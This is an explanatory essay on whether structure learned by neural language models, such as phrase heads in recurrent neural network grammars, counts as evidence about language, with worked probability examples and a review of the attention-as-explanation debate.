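# Neural models as scientific instruments: when the structure a model learns is evidence about language

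## Fitted models, latent variables and evidence

Linguists and computer scientists often study a language by fitting a model to text. They write a formula that gives every possible sentence a probability, then adjust the numbers in it to make the sentences of a real corpus as probable as possible. Sometimes the fitted model contains structure that nobody entered by hand, such as words sorted into something like nouns and verbs, or sentences divided into phrases. Some researchers report such structure as evidence about the language, for example as support for the old hypothesis that every phrase is built around one head word. This inference can go wrong because of the choice of model, the data or the comparison the researcher makes.

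In *What Do Recurrent Neural Network Grammars Learn About Syntax?*, Kuncoro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2016) argue that fitting a probabilistic model can test part of a theory. The theory supplies the model's assumptions, and the researcher can then inspect the fitted model's parameters and posteriors. The parameters are the numbers that fitting sets, and the posteriors are the probabilities the fitted model gives to things the data do not show, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence. They called such models "mini-scientists", but thought neural networks tend to be bad ones because people find their parameters hard to interpret, even though networks can represent a wider class of hypotheses than older statistical models can.

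*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake and co-authors, 2026) makes nearly the same complaint. In a Bayesian model, the researcher writes out the candidate hypotheses and how plausible each one is beforehand, which makes it easy to test one kind of mental representation against another. Neural networks offer no comparable way to run such tests, though they oversimplify less. Lake and co-authors' own remedy starts by training a network to mimic a Bayesian model. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, was less worried in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, a reply to remarks the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 2011. Norvig accepts that nobody can understand billions of parameters by looking at them one at a time, but thinks people can still learn from a model's properties, such as where it succeeds, where it fails and how well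 it learns as the data grow. Kuncoro and colleagues did something of this sort when they removed parts of their network, retrained it and compared the scores.

The likeness to a scientist is limited, because a scientist can abandon a whole framework, while fitting only finds the best numbers for a formula that somebody has already written, using text that somebody has already collected. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore limited their claims about what their network discovered to the genre and dialect of its data, which was newspaper English.

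### A sentence with two trees

"I saw the man with the telescope" has two readings, each with a different parse tree, which is a grouping of the words into phrases within phrases. If I used the telescope, "with the telescope" attaches to the verb phrase. If the man had it, "the man with the telescope" is a phrase of its own.

Let $x$ be the sentence and $z$ its tree. The text contains $x$ but not $z$, so $z$ is a latent variable, a quantity that is in the model's definition but not in the data. The model is defined by the joint probability $p(x, z; \theta)$, the probability of getting this sentence together with this tree when the parameters have the values $\theta$.

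The simplest model of this kind is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a list of rules for expanding phrases, each with a probability. The probability of a tree with its words is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it. Chater and Manning (2006), in *Probabilistic models of language processing and acquisition*, worked through a nearly identical sentence. The first three numbers below are theirs, and all of the numbers are arbitrary.

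| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| Verb phrase → verb, noun phrase, prepositional phrase | 0.25 |
| Verb phrase → verb, noun phrase | 0.75 |
| Noun phrase → noun phrase, prepositional phrase | 0.3 |
| All the rules that both trees share, multiplied together | 0.002 |

The tree in which I used the telescope needs the three-part verb phrase, so its joint probability is 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005. The tree in which the man had it needs the two-part verb phrase and the expanded noun phrase: 0.002 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.00045. Adding up over the trees gives the probability of the sentence whatever its structure, which is the marginal likelihood:

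$$p(x; \theta) = \sum_z p(x, z; \theta) = 0.0005 + 0.00045 = 0.00095$$

The posterior is each tree's share of that total:

$$p(z \mid x; \theta) = \frac{p(x, z; \theta)}{p(x; \theta)}$$

For the reading in which I used the telescope, this comes to 0.0005 / 0.00095, or about 53%. The shared 0.002 cancels out, so the result depends only on the probabilities of the rules on which the trees differ. If the three-part verb phrase had a probability of 0.4 and the two-part one 0.6, the same reading would get 69%.

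Fitting means choosing $\theta$ so that the whole corpus is as probable as possible. If people have already drawn the trees, this is mostly counting. Otherwise, a standard method called expectation-maximization alternates between computing the posterior over trees for every sentence under the current parameters and re-estimating the rules as though those posteriors were fractional counts. With the numbers in the table, the telescope sentence would count as 0.53 of a use of the three-part verb phrase and 0.47 of a use of the expanded noun phrase. No round lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a local peak, so two runs from different random starting values may end with different grammars.

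### When a neural network computes the probabilities

An obvious defect of the little grammar is that it gives the same 53% when "book" replaces "telescope", whereas most people change their reading, because nobody sees with a book. The grammar is context-free, which means it expands each phrase without regard to the words in the others.

A neural network can take the words into account. It is a function that turns vectors of numbers into other vectors through many multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, and its last step can output probabilities. Kim (2020), in *Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, distinguishes two ways to use one. A researcher can keep the grammar's assumptions and let a network compute the rule probabilities instead of storing each one separately. The model then learns differently because the rules share parameters. Or the researcher can drop the assumptions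 and let each word depend on everything before it. Storing those probabilities in a table would be infeasible. Norvig points out in his essay that with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, even a model that predicts each word from only the previous two needs $10^{15}$ probabilities. Kim's example of a network that uses all the earlier words in the sentence needs on the order of $d^2 + Vd + Kd$ parameters, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $d$ the length of the network's internal vectors and $K$ the number of values the latent variable can take. For $V$ = 100,000, $d$ = 500 and $K$ = 10, that is about 50 million.

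The posterior is harder to compute when each step in building a tree depends on everything before it. A sentence of 20 words has 1,767,263,190 possible trees, even if every phrase has exactly two parts. A context-free grammar lets us sum over them efficiently, because the same small phrase has the same probability wherever it appears. That method doesn't work without this independence, so Kuncoro and colleagues sampled 100 trees per sentence from a second network and estimated the sum from those. A posterior from a neural model is therefore often an approximation, sometimes one that another trained network supplies, and errors in the approximation can be mistaken for facts about the grammar.

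Networks also bring in a kind of invisible quantity that the older grammars lacked. A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, updates a vector at each step:

$$h_t = \sigma(U e_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $e_t$ is a vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the result of the previous step, $U$, $V$ and $b$ are parameters ($V$ is now a matrix, not the vocabulary), and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $h_t$ is a hidden state. Hidden states and latent variables support quite different claims, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing because neither appears in the text. The designer of a latent variable specifies its possible values in advance, such as parse trees or word classes, and the fitted model gives each value a probability. A hidden state is a single vector computed from the words and the parameters, and nobody has assigned meanings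 to its individual numbers. A researcher needs a further experiment to show that it carries information about the parse tree.

The recurrent neural network grammar that Kuncoro and colleagues studied has both a latent variable and hidden states. It builds a parse tree as it generates the words, and it computes a vector for every finished phrase. The evidence about phrase heads came from weights used in computing those vectors, so it is closer to evidence from hidden states, although the researchers designed the weights to be readable. The tree was latent only some of the time, because the model was trained on trees that people had drawn.

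### Two scores

A language model is any model that gives probabilities to strings of words, whether or not it uses trees. Researchers usually report its fit as perplexity. If a model gives a text of $N$ words the probability $p$, its perplexity is $p^{-1/N}$. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/100 would have a perplexity of 100, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely options for each word. Lower perplexity means a better fit. Kuncoro and colleagues report 169.3 for a model that looks only at the four preceding words, 113.4 for a recurrent network and 105.2 for the original version of the neural grammar.

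Those figures come from the Penn Treebank, the usual English treebank (a collection of sentences with parse trees drawn by people). A treebank can also be used to score a model's trees. The standard score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's phrases that are in the treebank's tree) and recall (the share of the treebank's phrases that the model found) into one number from 0 to 100. In the telescope sentence, the tree in which I used the telescope has five phrases of two or more words. The other tree has the same five plus "the man with the telescope". If the treebank has the first tree and the model produces the second, precision is 5/6, recall is 5/5 and F1 is 91, even though the model's tree gives the sentence the wrong meaning. A model with a high average F1 can therefore still be consistently wrong on the very construction a hypothesis is about.

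### What makes a finding evidence

Suppose a researcher trains a model on English text without parse trees and finds that it groups verbs with their objects, as textbook grammar does. In "I saw the man", for example, it treats "saw the man" as a phrase and leaves "I" outside. The researcher would like to conclude that the pattern is in the text for a learner to find.

The finding supports the hypothesis over a rival only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the rival is. An obvious rival here is that the model favours right-branching trees whatever text it gets. English objects follow their verbs, so this bias alone would group verb and object together. Suppose the finding has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis and 0.8 under the rival, and that the two start out equally credible. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of these probabilities,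 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. The odds go from even to 1.125 to 1, so this impressive-looking result raises the probability of the hypothesis only from 50% to 53%.

As a control, the researcher now reverses the word order of every sentence and refits the model on strings like "man the saw I". A right-branching bias would now group the verb with the subject. If the model still groups the verb with the object, the rival explanation can't easily account for the result, and its figure might fall to 0.2.

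| Finding | If the hypothesis is true | If the rival is true | Ratio | Even odds rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb grouped with object | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Same grouping after the control | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Same, but the control also makes learning harder | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 71% |

All the gain came from the rival's column, where the finding became less probable, while the hypothesis predicted the finding no better than before. In practice, most of the useful work in this field goes into making findings less probable under the rival. The last row is there because controls can introduce problems of their own, and reversed English may simply be harder for the model. The starting odds also matter, since a hypothesis that began at 10% would reach only 33% with the ratio of 4.5.

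Philosophers call the principle the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* notes that people tend to find one consequence odd. Only the ratio counts, so probabilities of 0.009 and 0.002 support the hypothesis exactly as strongly as 0.9 and 0.2. Bayesians derive the law from Bayes' theorem. Likelihoodists adopt it as an axiom and decline to assign probabilities to hypotheses. The classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and to Neyman and Pearson, rejects it. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues against it in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). A standard objection is that anyone can invent a rival after the fact, such as "this model was bound to produce exactly this tree". That rival gives the finding a probability of 1, so the law favours it over every serious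 hypothesis. A Bayesian can reply that such a rival deserves a tiny prior probability. For work with language models, the practical lesson is probably to name the rivals before looking at the results.

A more serious difficulty here is that likelihoodists apply the law of likelihood only to hypotheses that give the data a definite probability. They would apply it to "the chance of heads is 0.65" but not to "the chance of heads is above 0.65", which leaves the exact chance open. Nearly every hypothesis in linguistics is similarly vague. "Every phrase has a head", for example, gives no probability for what a particular network will do after training, so the 0.9 and the 0.2 have to be judgments, and controls are the best way to constrain them.

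A fitted model, on the other hand, gives the data a definite probability, but a better fit does not by itself show that the theory behind the model is right. The neural grammar has a perplexity of 105.2 and the plain recurrent network 113.4, so the grammar makes each word about 1.08 times as probable on average. Over 1,000 words that compounds to a ratio of more than $10^{32}$. But the two trained networks differ in several ways, including the hand-drawn trees the neural grammar had in training, and the ratio does not show which difference produced the better fit.

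Chater and Manning apply the same arithmetic to a case where the likelihoods are well defined. Suppose a learner wonders whether the grammar includes some constraint, and every sentence so far obeys it. If a sentence would obey it by chance with probability $p$, each one is $1/p$ times as probable with the constraint as without, and $n$ sentences give a ratio of $1/p^n$. With $p$ = 0.99, a thousand sentences give about 23,000. If the grammar with the constraint started out a million times less probable because it is more complex, the learner would need about 1,375 sentences for the two grammars to become equally probable. The long argument about what children could learn from what they hear then becomes a calculation, provided someone is willing to supply $p$ and the prior.

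### From grammar learning to neural models

Much of the practice began with that argument. Chomsky held in 1957 that probabilistic models offer "no particular insight" into the basic problems of syntax. The famous example compared "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse. An English speaker would have met neither, yet only the first is grammatical. In the 1960s Chomsky added that the language children hear is too limited and too imperfect for them to learn grammar without strong innate constraints, an argument now known as the poverty of the stimulus. Results in learning theory supported both sides. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that under certain assumptions no learner can settle on the right language however much it hears, and James Horning proved in 1969 that phrase-structure grammars are learnable to within a statistical tolerance if sentences arrive as independent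 random samples.

In 2001 Fernando Pereira tested Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" with a model that had a latent variable for word categories. Trained on newspaper text, the model made the sentence 200,000 times more probable than its reversal. This is strong evidence against the claim that no statistical model could separate the two, because that claim rules the result out. It is not evidence that the latent categories produced the difference, since Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model that had no categories, trained on books from before 1955, and still got a ratio of about 10,000.

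Learning whole trees from text was much harder. In 1992 Carroll and Charniak, in *Two Experiments on Learning Probabilistic Dependency Grammars from Corpora*, reported that learning failed with minimal constraints on the possible rules but succeeded, within the bounds of their task, with significant ones. A decade later Klein and Manning, in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, combined a model of phrases with a model of links between words and did better than with either alone. Chater and Manning report that the combined model got over 80% of phrase decisions correct on English without labelled examples, but that the links between words needed a built-in preference for short distances and for words with few dependents. Klein and Manning list several reasons people had for attempting this, including building treebanks, improving language models and arguing against the poverty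 of the stimulus, and of these three only the last requires the learned structure to be evidence of anything.

*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) brought neural networks into this line of work, keeping explicit phrase structure but dropping the independence assumptions. The model learned from treebanks and beat standard recurrent networks as a language model in English and Chinese. Kim's dissertation made the trees latent again and found that meaningful trees emerged only when the network estimating the posterior also had a tree-shaped design. Most of the field has since moved to large language models, which have no explicit trees, so researchers have to look for syntax in their hidden states or output.

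Researchers still disagree about what such models show about linguistic theory. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) holds that we can learn about language from them but that they do not replace linguistic theories. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues that a language model can embody a theory built on formal structure as well as one built on patterns of use, because a network can now be trained to start out disposed towards particular formal structures. If that is right, the success of language models alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two kinds of theory, and only more specific findings can distinguish them.

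Kuncoro and colleagues' experiments on phrase heads run into most of the problems that such findings raise. Someone who wants to use a trained model as evidence about language, or to judge a paper that does, has to ask:

1. What does the model stand for: a collection of text, a public language, or a speaker's mind? *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) is a recent entry in the philosophical debate on this.
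2. Which part of the model corresponds to the hypothesis, and could it have come out otherwise?
3. Do the data determine the structure, or would equally good fits contain different ones?
4. How much did the text teach, and how much did the designer build in?
5. If the structure is in hidden states, does a second model that predicts it from them reveal what the network learned, or only what the second model learned?
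6. Does the network's output change when someone alters that structure?
7. Do speakers behave as the structure implies they should?

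## A worked case: phrase heads in a neural grammar

In most theories of syntax, a phrase has a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is. "The hungry cat" is a noun phrase because of "cat", and "chased the mouse" is a verb phrase because of "chased". Kuncoro and colleagues asked whether a neural grammar would learn to build its phrases around heads without being given a rule to do so.

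They tested two hypotheses, headedness and endocentricity. Headedness is the claim that one privileged word, the head, largely determines how a phrase is represented. In a strong version, from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, the head alone represents the phrase. Other linguists have proposed several heads for difficult cases such as "cats and dogs". Endocentricity is the claim that a phrase gets its category from its parts, as a noun phrase does from its noun. An exocentric phrase gets its category from outside its parts. The standard example is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, since neither part has the category "sentence".

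### How the grammar builds a sentence

A recurrent neural network grammar builds a sentence and its tree together, keeping the unfinished parts on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. Each action opens a phrase of some type, generates a word, or closes the most recent phrase still open. Dyer and colleagues give the example "The hungry cat meows", which takes ten actions, not counting the full stop.

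| Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Open a sentence | S… |
| Open a noun phrase | S…, NP… |
| Generate "the", then "hungry", then "cat" | S…, NP…, the, hungry, cat |
| Close the noun phrase | S…, [the hungry cat] |
| Open a verb phrase | S…, [the hungry cat], VP… |
| Generate "meows" | S…, [the hungry cat], VP…, meows |
| Close the verb phrase | S…, [the hungry cat], [meows] |
| Close the sentence | [the hungry cat meows] |

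When the grammar closes a phrase, the composition function computes a single vector for the whole phrase, which replaces the parts on the stack. In the original design, two recurrent networks each read the phrase's label and then its parts, one from left to right and the other from right to left, and a further layer combines their results.

To choose the next action $a_t$, the grammar uses the stack, a buffer holding the words so far, and a history of past actions. The probability of a sentence $x$ with its tree $z$ is the product over all $n$ actions:

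$$p(x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Each tree corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions, so training on a treebank means maximizing the probability of the correct actions. The English training data were about 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. Later versions, such as the one in *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019), do not use hand-drawn trees.

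A bug in the first implementation dropped the last part of every phrase from the composition function's input, so for "the hungry cat" the function received only "the hungry". The last word of a simple English noun phrase is usually its head, so the bug removed the word that should matter most. Yet Dyer and colleagues found that English perplexity was better with the bug (102.4) than after they fixed it (105.2). The fix did improve other scores, raising F1 from 92.4 to 93.3 and lowering Chinese perplexity from 171.9 to 148.5. The missing words were still in the buffer, which probably limited the damage. But anyone choosing between the two versions by English perplexity alone would have kept the broken one.

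### Removing the stack

Kuncoro and colleagues started from the corrected grammar and retrained it without some of its components.

| Version | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full grammar | 93.3 | 105.2 |
| No action history | 93.2 | 105.7 |
| No buffer | 93.3 | 106.1 |
| No stack | 92.5 | 113.1 |
| Stack only | 93.6 | 101.2 |
| Stack only, with gated attention | 93.5 | 100.9 |

The past actions and the generated words together determine what is on the stack, so a grammar without a stack still has the same information. But it lacks the composition function, which only the stack uses. Kuncoro and colleagues conclude that composition is crucial to the grammar's performance.

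The result also shows that the hand-drawn trees alone do not explain why the neural grammar fits better than a plain recurrent network. The version without a stack was trained on the same trees, yet its perplexity of 113.1 is barely better than the plain network's 113.4.

I would still hesitate to attribute the whole effect to composition, since a stack also keeps syntactically recent material near its top, as Kuncoro and colleagues point out. Removing the stack removes this ordering along with the composition function. A grammar that kept the stack but left the words of closed phrases uncombined on it would separate the two effects. Kuncoro and colleagues also report a single figure for each version and mention no restarts, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.1 in F1 or 0.3 in perplexity would persist after retraining. The gap of 12 points in perplexity between the stack-only grammar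 and the one without a stack is safer evidence.

### Making the composition function readable

The original composition function gives no indication of which part of a phrase matters most. Kuncoro and colleagues therefore replaced it with one that gives each part an explicit weight, a technique called attention. Let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be the vectors for the parts of a phrase, $u$ the vector that summarizes the grammar's current state, and $o$ a vector for the phrase's label. The weights are

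$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left([c_1\ c_2\ \cdots]^\top V\,[u; o]\right)$$

The matrix $V$ contains parameters, and $[u; o]$ is the two vectors joined end to end. The multiplication gives each part a score, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The next step is to average the parts using these weights:

$$m = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i$$

A gate then mixes the average with $t$, a second vector for the label:

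$$g = \sigma(W_1 t + W_2 m + b)$$

$$c = g \odot t + (1 - g) \odot m$$

Here $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are parameters, $g$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors position by position. The resulting vector, $c$, goes back on the stack.

One of the phrases Kuncoro and colleagues list is "the final hour". Its weights are 0.00 for "the", 0.18 for "final" and 0.81 for "hour" (they miss 1 because of rounding). To see what the equations do with them, let the vector for "final" be (1, 0), the vector for "hour" (0, 1) and the label's vector (0.5, 0.5), all of which are invented. The average $m$ is then (0.18, 0.81). If the gate is 0.2 in both positions, the phrase's vector is

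$$c = 0.2 \times (0.5, 0.5) + 0.8 \times (0.18, 0.81) \approx (0.24, 0.75)$$

This looks much like "hour". But with a gate of 0.9, the same attention weights give about (0.47, 0.53), which looks like the label. A weight of 0.81 therefore means little unless we also know the gate, which Kuncoro and colleagues do not report.

### Where the weight went

A phrase with a single head should have nearly all its weight on one part. Kuncoro and colleagues measured this with the perplexity of the weights, which is roughly the number of parts that share them:

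$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i\right)$$

The measure is 1 if one part has all the weight. For "the final hour" it is about 1.6, out of a maximum of 3. "Canadian Auto Workers union president", one of the phrases with the most evenly spread weights, gets 4.7 out of 5. On test sentences the average was below 2 for every type of phrase. This is limited evidence that the weight is concentrated, because a phrase with two parts can never exceed 2. The averages were also well below what equal weights would give, which is better evidence.

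Even so, the peaked weights might come from the composition function rather than from English. The function blurs vectors when it averages them but passes one on intact when it gives that vector all the weight, so it might favour one part per phrase whatever text it was trained on. In that case, peaked weights would be nearly as likely even if English phrases had no heads. Training the same network on an artificial language without heads would help decide between the two explanations.

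The choice of part is more informative than the peakedness. These are some of the published examples:

| Phrase | Weights |
|---|---|
| their first test | their 0.00, first 0.23, test 0.77 |
| Apple, Compaq and IBM | Apple 0.62, comma 0.02, Compaq 0.10, and 0.01, IBM 0.25 |
| both stocks and futures | both 0.02, stocks 0.03, and 0.06, futures 0.88 |
| in + noun phrase | in 0.93, noun phrase 0.07 |
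| handle + noun phrase | handle 0.09, noun phrase 0.91 |
| did + n't + verb phrase | did 0.39, n't 0.60, verb phrase 0.01 |
| to + verb phrase | to 0.99, verb phrase 0.01 |

In simple noun phrases the last noun gets the most weight and the determiner almost none, as a linguist would expect. In prepositional phrases the preposition gets the most weight, which rules out the simplest rival explanation, that the last item always gets the most weight. When a conjunction joins single nouns, the first or the last noun may get the most weight, but when it joins whole noun phrases, "and" does. Kuncoro and colleagues observe that linguists have argued for each of these analyses, and that the network's weights reflect the same confusion. It may also be that the data don't settle the matter, in which case training the network again from a different starting point might have distributed the weights differently.

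In a simple verb phrase, such as "handle" plus an object, most of the weight surprisingly goes to the object, contrary to every standard set of head rules.

### Agreement with hand-written head rules

Treebanks usually don't mark heads, so computational linguists have written rules to find them. Two common sets are the Collins rules, named after Michael Collins's parser, and the Stanford rules. Kuncoro and colleagues treated the part of each phrase with the most weight as its head and used these heads to attach every word in the sentence to the word that governs it. They did the same with each set of hand-written rules and compared the results. The percentage of words with the same governor, called the unlabelled attachment score, was 49.8% against the Collins rules and 40.4% against the Stanford rules.

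The abstract describes the weights as "largely agreeing" with head rules, which is hard to reconcile with a score below 50. The disagreement varied widely by part of speech. Measured against the Collins rules, the governor was wrong for about 90% of verbs, about half of nouns, 30% of determiners and 6% of particles (such as "up" in "give up").

Whether 49.8% is good depends on what guessing would achieve, and Kuncoro and colleagues give no such baseline. Sangati and Zuidema (2009), in *Unsupervised Methods for Head Assignments*, come close to providing one. They compared several ways of choosing heads with a set of 700 hand-annotated sentences from the same newspaper:

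| Method | Phrases with the correct head |
|---|---|
| Rightmost part | 40.70% |
| Random part | 43.96% |
| Leftmost part | 47.63% |
| Their best automatic method | 74.05% |
| Collins-type rules | 84.51% |

These figures are based on phrases and the 49.8% on words, so we cannot compare them directly. Attachment scores tend to be lower, since one wrong head can misattach several words. In *Learning Constituent Headedness* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, rules that found the right head for 67.89% of English phrases attached only 51.39% of words correctly. By that rough comparison, the network did better than chance, but running the random baseline on the same trees would have settled the question quickly.

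Qi and colleagues' numbers also raise a doubt about the standard used to judge the network. In their evaluation, Collins-style rules scored 67.89% against heads derived from the Penn Treebank's dependency annotation, which links each word to its governor. The same family of rules scored 84.51% in Sangati and Zuidema's evaluation, which used a different annotation. The 51.39% figure is close to the score that Kuncoro and colleagues' network got against the Collins rules, so two human conventions can disagree with each other as much as the network disagreed with one of them.

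Some of these disagreements are matters of convention. The English dependency data make the noun the head in 97.98% of prepositional phrases, such as "house" in "in the house", while the French and Chinese data nearly always choose the preposition. When Qi and colleagues trained a head-finder on the English data and applied it to French, it found the right head in 0.09% of prepositional phrases. They describe headedness as "partially an annotation contract". So when Kuncoro and colleagues' network puts its weight on prepositions, it matches one convention but not another. A score against either would be a poor measure of whether the network had learned heads.

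Kuncoro and colleagues point out that their network was not trained to parse, so training set its weights to make the data as probable as possible, at least locally. But the choice of head may make little difference to performance, which is another reason not to read too much into the particular heads. Qi and colleagues trained the same parser with rule-based heads and with learned heads, and got F1 scores of 96.24 and 96.32. Sangati and Zuidema gave another parser random heads, and its score fell only from 86.20 to 84.58. These are parsing scores, not likelihoods, but they suggest that a network could learn quite different heads with little loss in performance.

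### Training without labels

To test the second hypothesis, Kuncoro and colleagues retrained the gated-attention grammar on trees with the labels removed. These trees still showed where each phrase began and ended, but not whether it was a noun phrase or a verb phrase. Scored on phrase boundaries alone, the grammar reached an F1 of 94.2 with labels and 93.5 without. They also projected the phrase vectors from the unlabelled version into two dimensions, where the vectors mostly clustered by treebank category. Clauses introduced by words like "for" and "by" were near prepositional phrases that begin with the same words, and clauses with and without "that" were close together. They concluded that phrase representations are largely endocentric.

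Removing the labels lowered the score by a small amount, 0.7 points, which raised the shortfall from a perfect score by about 12%, from 5.8 points to 6.5. Removing the stack caused a similarly small drop of 0.8, from which they concluded that composition is crucial. The comparison is loose, because only one of the scores takes labels into account. The stack result is also supported by a large change in perplexity, and they report no perplexity for the unlabelled grammar.

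A more basic problem is that the people who drew the brackets had the categories in mind. They bracketed "the hungry cat" because they took it to be a noun phrase, so much of the label's effect on the tree remains after the label is removed. Kuncoro and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple methods recovered the usual categories from bracketed text, and they say their own results confirm that the bracketing supplies most of the information needed. That conclusion is well supported, but it assumes the bracketing is given, so it is little evidence about a learner who has to find the phrases too.

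The test also does not distinguish endocentric phrases from exocentric ones. The category "sentence" belongs to neither of its parts, but a learner can guess it from a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. An exocentric grammar with predictable labels would therefore also lose little when the labels are removed, so the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is close to 1. To favour endocentricity, the experiment would need phrases whose category a learner could not work out from the parts if the exocentric account were true.

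### Do attention weights explain a model?

The case for heads depends on treating a word's attention weight as a measure of its importance to the network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained recurrent networks with attention on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions. They reasoned that if the weights explained the networks' outputs, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted, and that different weights should produce different outputs.

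Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between the weights and a measure of the output's sensitivity to each word was about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 would mean the same order, and around 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. In one hostile review, "waste" had a large share of the weight. Jain and Wallace found a different set of weights that put more weight on other words, notably "was", and left the network's output at 0.01, firmly negative. They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was a task in which a few words, when present, nearly determined the answer.

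Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the weights Jain and Wallace found were not real alternatives to the originals. A trained part of the network computes the original weights, but Jain and Wallace had disconnected it and searched for new weights one text at a time. They had not shown that any network would produce such weights across a whole dataset. They had shown that other explanations exist, but that doesn't make the original one false.

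So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a network to give the same outputs as the original with weights as different as possible. On film reviews, it classified as well as the original (an F1 of 0.906 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.902), while its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 on a measure whose maximum is about 0.69. But the new weights did worse than the original's when Wiegreffe and Pinter used each set as a fixed guide for a simpler model that handles every word separately.

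| Weights given to the simpler model | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|
| From the original network | 0.905 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.888 |
| Equal for all words | 0.863 |
| From a network trained to differ | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced the full network to use equal weights, and its score on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They wrote that attention is not an explanation in such a case, because the network doesn't need it.

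They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects what the network did. Using learned structure as evidence requires a faithful explanation. Comparing the weights with the Collins rules tests only plausibility, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) questions whether human judgment is a good baseline for explanations.

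The dispute remains unresolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which words matter when other methods exist for that purpose, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, said the debate was unlikely to end soon. Several recent papers have instead tested the attention weights of the particular model they use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but still checks what happens to its model's predictions when the highest-weighted sentences are removed. *CVTA* (2026), which studies a time-series forecasting model, reports that removing the lowest-weighted variables had almost no effect on the error, and concludes that the weights are faithful.

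*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies systems that detect fake speech. In one attention mechanism, the weights correlated with the measured effects of the inputs in one condition (0.62) but not in another (−0.28, not significant), although they were numerically stable in both. So even if every restart of the grammar gave the verb's object the most weight, that would not prove that the weight matters.

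*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes, as many now do, that only interventions can show what a network uses. Researchers agree less about how to run and score them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) would count an intervention only if training had prepared the model for it, which would exclude Jain and Wallace's substituted weights. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that different measures of faithfulness rank the same explanations differently, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

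### Is the object really the centre of the verb phrase?

Kuncoro and colleagues left their "noun-centered verb phrase hypothesis" to future work. I suspect it mostly reflects a mistake in interpreting the model, though their experiments can't rule out a discovery.

One reason is that the grammar adds a vector for "verb phrase" to every verb phrase, which already conveys that there is a verb inside. The attention weights can then go to whatever the label leaves out, such as the object. Kuncoro and colleagues don't report the gate values, which would show how much the label contributes. They also don't report the attention weights of the grammar trained without labels. If those weights moved back to the verb, the label would be the likely explanation.

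Another possible explanation is the order in which the grammar works. A subject such as "the hungry cat" closes before the grammar generates the verb, so its vector has to convey that "cat" is singular. By the time a verb phrase closes, the grammar has already generated a verb that agrees with the subject, and often all that remains is a full stop or a conjunction. Information about the verb may therefore be of little further use. This would explain why noun phrases look conventional and verb phrases don't, but not why the object is useful.

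A weight of 0.91 on the object is also hard to interpret. If the verb's vector were ten times as long as the object's, the two would contribute about equally to the average. The vectors may overlap in content as well. Jain and Wallace found that weights matched other measures of importance much better when each vector came from one word alone (a correlation of about 0.65 on film reviews, against 0.37 otherwise). They suspected that recurrent networks weaken the match by mixing information from the whole text into every vector. Kuncoro and colleagues do not make clear whether a recurrent network still reads the parts of a phrase before the attention step. If it does, the object's vector already contains some information about the verb.

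Even if all these worries came to nothing and the object did dominate the vector, a claim about heads in English would need a further argument. Sangati and Zuidema list several things linguists have meant by a head, including the part that determines agreement, the part that carries the inflections, the part that governs the form of its neighbours and the part that could stand in for the whole phrase. None of these is the same as having the most influence on a vector that helps predict the next action.

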